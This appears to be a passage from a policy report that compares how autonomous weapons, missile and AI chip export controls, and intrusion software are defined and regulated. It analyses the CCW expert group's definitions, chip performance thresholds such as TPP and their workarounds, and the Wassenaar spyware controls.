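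"Select" is much harder to define. In NATO doctrine, selecting a target involves several steps. Political leaders approve sets of targets, intelligence staff find and describe candidates, and officers check that each is lawful and rank those that remain. Finally, the crew confirms that the object in front of it is the approved target. No weapon in use is known to do all this by itself. The most cited candidate is the Turkish-made Kargu-2 attack drone. A UN panel reported that it was used in Libya in 2020 and could "fire, forget and find". Sari points out that the panel's account does not establish that the drone performed the earlier steps.

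If "select" meant the whole process of choosing a target, including deciding what kind of thing to attack, the definition would cover no weapon in service. Britain took a similarly strict view in 2018, when it argued that the Phalanx, a naval air-defence gun, can detect targets that fit its settings but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. The expert group chose a broader reading, under which people may decide in advance what kind of thing to attack, such as one type of armoured vehicle, and the weapon still counts if it finds the individual vehicles itself.

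"Identify" is no clearer. Sari finds five meanings in the group's debates, including detecting that something is there, matching it to a stored profile (the more usual meaning) and judging that it is a lawful target. Some delegations had the legal meaning in mind and welcomed the word because they thought it strengthened the principle of distinction, the rule that forces may attack only fighters and military objects. But a machine that compares radar signals with a library makes no legal judgment, so almost every existing weapon would fall outside the definition if lawyers adopted that meaning.

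Approving each attack counts as "intervention", but programming a target profile before launch does not. A weapon that cannot fire without approval is therefore outside the definition. A stop button does not take a weapon outside the definition, because the weapon can still attack if nobody presses the button. An optional approval mode does not either, because the weapon can still act alone in its automatic mode.

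Paragraph 25 does not specify how much thought an approval requires. Sari notes that some targeting software already leaves its operator little to do except confirm its suggestions, and an officer who confirms each one within seconds could keep a weapon outside the definition. The approval box imagined for the coding agent Mender has the same weakness.

Sari's blog post describes another uncertainty in the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch said that the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network a different sensor may find the target each time. Read literally, the text could cover any sensor or computer that *may* contribute to an autonomous attack, and governments might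 then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon.

### A mine, a gun and a drone

A simple naval mine explodes when a ship touches it, perhaps months after the crew that laid it has left. It engages a target without human intervention but hardly selects one. Sari says of mines in general that they typically only react to a stimulus, without applying criteria or choosing between targets.

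This is less true of more advanced naval mines. Some respond to a ship's noise, magnetic field or pressure wave, and can be set to ignore small vessels or to let several ships pass before detonating. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979, detected submarines by sound and released a homing torpedo at them. It matched targets to a profile, so a mine of this type probably meets the definition.

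The United States has argued that the group need not deal with landmines because another CCW protocol already does. That argument is much weaker for naval mines, because the protocol excludes anti-ship mines at sea and the main treaty on naval mines dates from 1907.

The Phalanx gun fits the definition more clearly. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, identifies which are threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, without input from the crew. Paragraph 25 probably includes it because it can shoot down crewed aircraft. A definition based on primary function might have excluded it, because its main job is to stop missiles, which have nobody on board.

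The third case is a small attack drone. Its pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, and the drone then follows the vehicle and hits it even if the radio link fails. The June 2026 text excludes a system when the people responsible for an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets", and in den Bosch confirmed that the final report does the same. A "specific group" might be a particular formation they have identified, but a class of targets, such as "tanks in this valley", does not qualify. The drone is outside the definition because the pilot has already chosen the vehicle.

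If a software update let the same drone search for another vehicle of the same type after losing the first, it could find its own targets, as the Israeli Harpy does. The Harpy flies over an area, compares radar signals with a library of hostile ones and attacks the source of any match. The main definition depends on what the machine can do, but the exclusion depends on how people plan an attack, so the updated drone might be outside the definition on a flight against one marked vehicle and inside it on the next. An inspector who examined the drone in a warehouse could establish only what it can do, not how people plan to use it.

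### Exclusions and the two-tier approach

At the group's session in March 2026, some delegations warned that the draft could cover homing missiles and other existing weapons that armed forces can use lawfully. Listing exceptions is one way to avoid covering too much. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines or to autonomous tools for attacks on computers. It requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exempts certain human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The Pentagon thus narrows a definition by function with a list of artifacts and purposes. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that these definitions need only an update.

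The other response is a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would keep the definition broad but ban only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. For example, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that cannot otherwise comply with the laws of war. It also prohibits using any lethal autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

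All other lethal autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission. A Phalanx on a warship could easily meet these conditions, but a drone that hunted for vehicles across a city for a week could not.

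An overly broad definition does less harm under this approach, because falling within the definition does not mean a ban. But the first tier of the December draft adds little, since the laws of war already forbid the use of weapons that cannot comply with them. ICRC (2026) proposes a more substantive ban, on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military whatever their use at the time. Both rules depend on the target, which is easier to state in advance than whether a weapon can comply with the law in general.

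The group weakened the text in its final week. Some delegations found that "shall" in one paragraph sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties, so In den Bosch removed the paragraph. Austria regretted this because the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session. Switzerland, which wanted to keep the two tiers, called the remaining text the minimum for moving forward.

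### A treaty, existing law or better control

Austria and the ICRC want states to turn the group's text into a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also describes the text as a sufficient foundation. The case for a treaty is partly that it would make the law more certain. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open questions.

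ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The delegate accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Türkiye joined the consensus on the report with the understanding that paragraph 25 is descriptive and the text creates no new obligations.

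The laws of war apply to every weapon, so they cover autonomous weapons even if no treaty names them. But they do not settle how much of a decision a commander may leave to a machine. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. The ICRC suggests that they must complete this check before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that they cannot, because the duty concerns the actual object attacked. If the order is to attack any tank of a certain type, nobody knows at launch which tank that will be, so the weapon would have to perform part of the check. This disagreement about what the rule requires weakens the claim that existing law suffices.

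Sari concludes that the verbs matter less than how people and the system divide the work. Switzerland made a similar point in 2018, telling the group that the issue is the nature of the tasks a weapon performs autonomously, not autonomy itself. The Phalanx supports this view, since the same gun in the same mode poses little danger to civilians in mid-ocean but a great deal beside a busy airport. These critics still need a definition, because a rule that requires human control must specify which weapons need it. They can make the definition's exact boundary less important by attaching duties that vary with the circumstances.

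The CCW's review conference in November 2026 had to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. They agreed to further talks and left open whether any future measures would bind them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attribute this result to American and Russian opposition. Since paragraph 25 creates no legal duties, no government yet has a reason to design a weapon around it.

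## Missiles and chips: performance thresholds and limits on access

Manufacturers have designed products around export controls for decades, because those controls have legal force and many of them depend on published numbers. An export-control list describes goods that require a licence to be sent to certain countries. Each entry on the US Commerce Control List has a code. The code for AI chips is 3A090, in which "3" stands for electronics and "A" for physical goods rather than software or technical know-how. The entry states technical features, such as a minimum speed, and the reasons for the control, which determine where exports need a licence.

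An exporter compares the entry with its product's data sheet. If the product has the listed features, the exporter looks up the destination and either applies for a licence or finds a licence exception. If the product matches no entry, the exporter usually needs no licence. The main exception is an end-use control, which applies because of how an item will be used or who will use it, whatever the item is.

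Regulators like numerical thresholds because a manufacturer, a customs officer and a judge can all read the same figure and reach the same answer. Several governments can apply the same threshold without agreeing about a buyer's motives. Because a threshold is a rule in Kaplow's sense, an engineer also knows in advance exactly how much performance to remove to avoid the control.

### The missile line at 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

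Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest controls apply to Category I, which covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A crude nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and 300 km is about the range an attacker would need in the smallest likely war zones. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting Category I systems, but they may judge Category II exports case by case.

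A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so members have to consider what a system could do with a different load, not only what the seller advertises. Sellers have still advertised missiles just under the limits. Russia lists the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia gave their BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 km, and India tested longer-range versions after it joined the regime in 2016.

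Large drones caused the opposite problem. The regime covers them because, like cruise missiles, they are unmanned aircraft, but the American Reaper, which exceeds both thresholds, normally flies home after its mission. The United States wanted to sell such drones and could not persuade the other members to change the text. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, which moved the Reaper out of the strictest category. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft. The two thresholds from 1987 stayed the same. A threshold can settle whether a drone exceeds it and still leave governments free to reinterpret how exports of that drone should be treated.

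### The 2022 chip test and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced the first AI chip thresholds in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for export to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and its speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.

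Multiplying by the number of bits makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. A chip typically works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so without the multiplication its score would depend on which figure the maker quoted. The second condition concerned training, in which thousands of chips work together on a large model and constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow links leave chips idle.

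The thresholds closely matched the A100, a data-centre AI chip that Nvidia had released in 2020. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. It later slowed the links on its faster H100 and sold that version as the H800. The test covered only chips that met every condition, so Nvidia could slow the links and leave the arithmetic speed unchanged.

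According to *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had written special software to make better use of the H800's slower links. The limit may have given them more work and slowed them down, but it did not prevent them from training a model that competed with leading American ones.

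### TPP, performance density and the H20

BIS replaced the test a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the condition on links and kept the speed score under the name total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This counts as two operations, so the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. Data sheets usually count both operations already, so TPP is normally the advertised speed times the bit length. If a data sheet also advertises a higher speed for calculations that skip zeros, the exporter has to use the lower speed.

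The second measure is new:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres

The density threshold addresses a workaround that a speed limit alone would allow. Suppose a company cut an A100 in half and sold the halves as two chips, each with a TPP of 2,496. Neither would reach the TPP threshold of 4,800, but a customer could buy twice as many. Each half would still have the same density as the whole chip, because its speed and area would both halve.

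The strictest part of the entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second part covers somewhat weaker chips, with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

For the A100, using 8-bit operations, TPP is 2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992, which is above the 4,800 threshold. Its logic area is 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. That density would put even a slower chip in the strictest part.

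Nvidia then built the H20 for China. Its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is 814 mm², so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91, below the 3.2 threshold for a chip of its speed. Nvidia used a die the size of an H100's and left much of its arithmetic capacity unused, which lowered the density. At the same speed, a chip smaller than 740 mm² would have needed a licence.

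| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 line? | Over a 2023 line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but neither 2023 measure accounts for memory. A language model has to read its weights from memory to produce each word or part of a word, and this often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 moves about 4.0 terabytes per second from memory, against 3.35 for the standard H100. It is therefore poor for training but good for running a finished model, including an agent that generates long chains of text before it acts. BIS had chosen a measure suited to the use it worried about most in 2022, but by 2025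 running models had become much more important.

The 2023 entry also contains a test of purpose. It does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, but it does cover a gaming card above 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, had a TPP of about 5,285. In China, Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 4090 D, which had a TPP of about 4,700.

### Selling above the line

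In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government thus restricted a named product without first revising the thresholds. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would hand over 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter ending in October.

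In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. BIS kept that threshold but in January 2026 changed its policy for judging licence applications "from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case review" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 and AMD's competing MI325X both fall within these limits.

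Besides limiting chip speed, the rule published in the Federal Register caps sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States and requires screening of remote users. It keeps the presumption of denial for sites outside China that belong to companies headquartered there. An independent American laboratory must also check every shipment's TPP, memory and links, as Tom's Hardware reports in *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

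Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small numbers of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them. A month later, the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. If China received them all, its AI companies would have about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply that year. The H20 and H200 show that the threshold by itself determines only which exports need the government's permission. The government can grant or refuse that permission for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

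### From the chip to its use

Controls on shipments also don't stop people from using chips remotely, a gap that matters much less for missiles. "You don't need to have a computer in your basement to use AI chips," Lennart Heim, who studies the control of computing power, told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, with only data crossing the Chinese border.

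BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to limit how much computing power reached most countries. It capped each middle-tier country's chip imports at a combined TPP of 790 million over three years, or roughly 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

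An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its entry for AI model weights, and adds an end-use control on data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

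According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a listed AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000.

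"Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. Such knowledge is easier to prove than a poisoner's or burglar's secret intention, because there are contracts, invoices and corporate records to check. The control also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, regardless of what it plans to compute, so it applies equally to a Chinese hospital group and a Chinese weapons laboratory.

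A separate part of the rule depends on geography alone. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### What counts towards 12 million

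Rhodium Group's figures imply a TPP of 15,800 for each H100, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The same calculation gives about 330 of Nvidia's later B200s. Because BIS set the threshold in TPP rather than as a number of chips, it need not amend the rule each time a faster chip appears.

The rule's threshold is low compared with its stated aim. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as meant to hinder companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, or super intelligence, is the US government's current term). DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in the threshold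 imagined for Mender. But the same chips could serve a finished model to many customers, and the test covers that use too because it does not mention training.

Suppose a company in Johor, Malaysia, rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at one site and 500 at another. Each site has a TPP of 7.9 million, below the threshold. But if they are "linked data centers", the total is 15.8 million and the control applies. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. The definition depends on how the sites work together, not on their distance or ownership, so an operator cannot avoid the control by splitting one service between two buildings.

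The control does not prevent a customer from splitting its rentals among unrelated operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten firms and stay below the threshold at each. Chips split this way would be awkward to use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for answering customers' questions, since each answer needs only a few chips. The control therefore probably restricts training more effectively than running models, even though it covers both.

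A later change of use can also require a licence, even if the chips never move and a different company now owns them. For example, the company in Johor could need one if it imported its chips for Malaysian banks and later rented them to a Chinese firm above the threshold. The usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts does not apply. These provisions apply throughout a chip's working life, whereas the 2022 and 2023 tests applied to its specifications at the time of export.

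The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what customers see. This exemption may be the hardest part to enforce because it depends on what the chips are used for. The same chips can rank videos and then train a language model a few hours later, and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at the hardware.

### Objections from industry and from critics who want more

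Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points for companies to challenge in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027. The firm also doubts BIS's claims about past arrangements. Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This penalty applies to their future chip supplies, which suggests BIS is unsure whether it could punish the existing service.

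The rule requires a licence to export or transfer the chips, which includes changing their use. Wiley notes that the bureau has narrowed its old position on cloud services without abandoning it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the industry research firm of that name, therefore goes too far in describing the rule as treating remote access as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, would bring remote access itself under export law, giving a firmer basis to a control that now covers a service through the hardware it runs on.

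Industry's larger complaint is about cost. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. In SemiAnalysis's own article, *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that suppliers and investors are pulling back from anything connected with China. The rule was presumably meant to stop some of the delayed or cancelled business, so the $12.58 billion total does not measure over-inclusion. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), Singapore's ministries said they were consulting companies about the effects but did not condone the use of Singapore to evade other countries' export laws.

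Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a more general objection in May 2025, calling the chip controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. SemiAnalysis takes a position between Huang's and that of the strictest critics. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published a few days before the rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests.

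Critics who want stricter controls point to how many chips have already reached China. Patel and colleagues estimate that China has obtained restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that would be around a million chips. The estimate excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. A better definition of restricted chips would not stop smuggling, because smugglers move chips that the rules already cover.

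The Institute for Progress describes a similar failure in manufacturing. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The control already covered those dies, but TSMC did not know who its customer was. BIS now presumes that certain advanced chips were designed for data centres and belong in the strictest part of the entry, unless somebody shows otherwise. The November rule narrows the ways to rebut that presumption. Like Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the presumption puts the burden of explanation on the people who know what the item is for.

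### How much still depends on a number

The definition of linked data centres, the provisions on changes of use and the exemption for recommendation systems all describe what people do with chips, so a chip designer can't avoid them by slowing the connection between chips or making a chip larger. But the duty to get a licence begins at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, and that threshold will need revision even though it already accounts for faster chips. It may become too lenient as developers find ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. More ordinary businesses will also cross it as they use more computing each year, though BIS meant it for unusually large customers.

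The control also depends on the older thresholds, because it covers only chips in entry 3A090 and related entries. EconoTimes notes that the rule identifies products by these classifications without naming a manufacturer. By the 2023 figures, the H20 is not in 3A090. A data centre abroad could therefore rent 10,000 H20s to a Chinese company, with a combined TPP of 23.7 million, and apparently stay outside the new control. That total is nearly twice the threshold for use, but the chips would not count because Nvidia designed each one to stay below a threshold for speed.

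## Intrusion software: an export control written by function

Spyware has no measure like a chip's processing speed for which a regulator could set a threshold. Governments first agreed to control spyware exports as a class in December 2013, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 at the time) that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They described the software by what it does to a computer. Members revise the group's control lists each year by consensus, but a change has legal force in a member state only once that state writes it into its own law.

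### Surveillance tools and the Arab Spring

According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), the Arab Spring uprisings revealed that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment that had gone to the Libyan government, and campaigners pressed Britain to restrict such sales under its existing powers. In 2013 Britain and France secured two additions to the Wassenaar lists. One covered systems that monitor internet traffic across a city or country. The other concerned "intrusion software", which gets into a particular phone or computer.

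The best-known sellers of intrusion software were FinFisher in Munich and Hacking Team in Milan. FinFisher's program, FinSpy, takes complete control of a phone. According to ECCHR, a human rights law organisation in Berlin, FinSpy's operator can locate the phone's owner at any time, record calls and chats, and copy all the data.

### The definition, clause by clause

The US Commerce Department reproduced the agreed definition in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). To fit the definition, a program must meet two conditions.

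The program must first be "specially designed or modified" to escape detection by monitoring tools, which include antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the machine. "Specially designed" is an export law term that makes the control less likely to cover a product that only happens to be usable for the listed purpose.

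The program must also either take or change data on the device, or modify the "standard execution path" of another program so that the other program carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, which programmers use to find errors, as well as copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost equipment. It does not mention police, dissidents, consent or harm. It defines the software by function, although "specially designed" hints at purpose.

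The control covers equipment and programs specially designed to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. It also covers "technology", meaning the technical know-how for developing intrusion software. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a paper for the digital rights group Access, Anderson applies this to the companies' catalogues. Exporters need a licence for the equipment that plants the FinSpy program on a target's phone, the server that communicates with it and the console from which an officer operates it, but not for the hidden program, because it is intrusion software.

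Anderson takes this indirect approach as a sign that the drafters wanted to avoid covering too much. Controlling intrusion software itself would also have had an absurd result, because a journalist who flew abroad with an infected phone would have been exporting a controlled item.

### Why defenders' tools fit the description

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. A tester's software has to evade detection and control the machines it enters, or the test would reveal little about a real attack. Commercial penetration-testing products therefore deliver and communicate with intrusion software, as FinFisher's products do. The main difference is that the network's owner has agreed to the intrusion.

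The entry for technology caused a similar problem for reports of security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove it is real. The researcher then explains to the manufacturer how the exploit works. That explanation may count as know-how for developing intrusion software.

The drafters do not seem to have intended this. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials told the campaign group they had never meant to catch legitimate research tools. The group supported controls on spyware but worried about the technology entry. In October 2014, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues warned of extensive harm to security research and defensive software in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, and proposed a different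 definition.

### The American draft of 2015

The EU put the control into effect in January 2015. In May, the United States published a draft that was stricter in parts than the Wassenaar text. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions, even for mass-market software. The draft explicitly covered penetration-testing products. It also set a policy of presumptive denial for products with rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or with zero-day exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about.

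The public docket lists 264 comments, and the Commerce Department later put the number at almost 300. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters had three main complaints: the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, they would require licences for many legitimate transactions, and the control on technology could cripple security research.

Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would need thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of licences under the control. Google's engineers discuss flaws across many countries, so the control could apply to their emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations in person. Martin and Willis argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug to the company that can fix it. The security companies Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition of intrusion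 software also covered ordinary protective products, because these attach to a system and modify its code.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, said the United States would try to have the control removed altogether. That December the other members refused even to narrow the wording, but they agreed to changes a year later.

### Exemptions by purpose and user

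The 2017 changes narrowed the control without changing the definition of intrusion software. "Command and control" replaced vaguer words about operating intrusion software and communicating with it. A new note excluded software that only delivers updates with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator. Another note excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Under both terms, the recipient must be responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the incident, and the exchange must be for that purpose.

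The United States adopted this text in October 2021, and its controls took effect in March 2022. It added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The table shows the exception's main limits. "Countries of concern" here means countries that the United States lists for national security reasons or under an arms embargo.

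| Recipient or use | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest US sanctions, such as Iran | No |
| A government body in a country of concern, or in one listed over nuclear, chemical, biological or missile proliferation | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A bank, insurer, hospital or US subsidiary in a country of concern | Yes |
| Any other private recipient in a country of concern | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
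| Any recipient, if the exporter has reason to know of use on a system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator | No |

The last row is close to the purpose rule imagined for the coding agent Mender, which covered altering a computer without its owner's consent. Like the knowledge test for data centres, it does not require proof of what anyone secretly intended. It also separates attack from defence better than the definition does. A penetration tester has the owner's permission, usually in a contract, but a police force that secretly infects a suspect's phone does not. The exception therefore apparently never covers spyware sold for its normal use, even to a friendly government.

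The Commerce Department expected the rule to produce about 170 more licence applications a year from all exporters. Both this forecast and Google's come from interested parties, but the gap between them suggests how much the exemptions reduced the need for licences.

Applying the exemptions still takes judgment. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) gives the example of an American professional who trains a corporate partner's security staff in a country of concern. The exception covers the training if only the partner's staff attend. If officials of that country's government also attend, the professional needs a licence, even though the software and the lesson are the same.

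### Can function separate attack from defence?

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015) that the drafters tried to describe a technical capability without judging anyone's intentions, and failed. Nothing in a program's code shows which execution path is "standard". The word has to mean the path the programmers intended rather than the one the program usually takes, because good software also has to handle rare conditions correctly. There is generally no technical way to recover that intention from the code.

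Many helpful programs also change execution paths, and security patches do so by design. Bratus argues that the condition about defeating protective countermeasures does not exclude defenders either, because ransomware protects itself with such measures and people who repair infected machines have to get past them. In effect, the definition covers anything that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend.

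Bratus is right to criticise "standard execution path". In Kaplow's terms, the clause looks like a rule but works as a standard, because somebody has to decide afterwards what the programmers meant. The criticism is weaker against the control as a whole, because a licensing officer can recognise a FinFisher server as a system for commanding spyware without deciding what "standard execution path" means.

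Anderson defends the control by arguing that it applies to a narrow group of products with little legitimate use outside policing and intelligence. Anderson considers Metasploit, a penetration-testing program, exempt because it is generally available to the public. But in 2015 the Commerce Department read the same words as covering commercial penetration-testing products, so the text was less narrow than Anderson believed. The department's 2022 guidance still describes much of this software as specially designed to deliver and command intrusion software. Many of these products avoid the new entry only because they use encryption and fall under older encryption controls.

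Supporters can fairly say that the exemptions repaired most of the damage to research, but the exemptions did so by adding the purposes and users that the definition had left out. Anderson had already advised officials to consider a product's advertising, customers and end use along with its technical specification. The description of function still matters because it determines which exporters have to ask whether they need a licence, but exporters cannot use it to identify which exports are harmful.

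A narrower description of function might not have worked better. The entry for network surveillance, from the same 2013 agreement, applies only to systems that perform every function on a list, including searching traffic for personal information and mapping relationships between people. It drew far fewer comments in the United States, but according to Anderson it probably misses equipment for inspecting internet traffic and for lawful interception, whose sale to abusive governments had often caused controversy. A seller might also avoid the control by leaving out one listed function. To prevent this, American law prohibits the export if the exporter intends the equipment to become part of a complete system, which is again a test of purpose.

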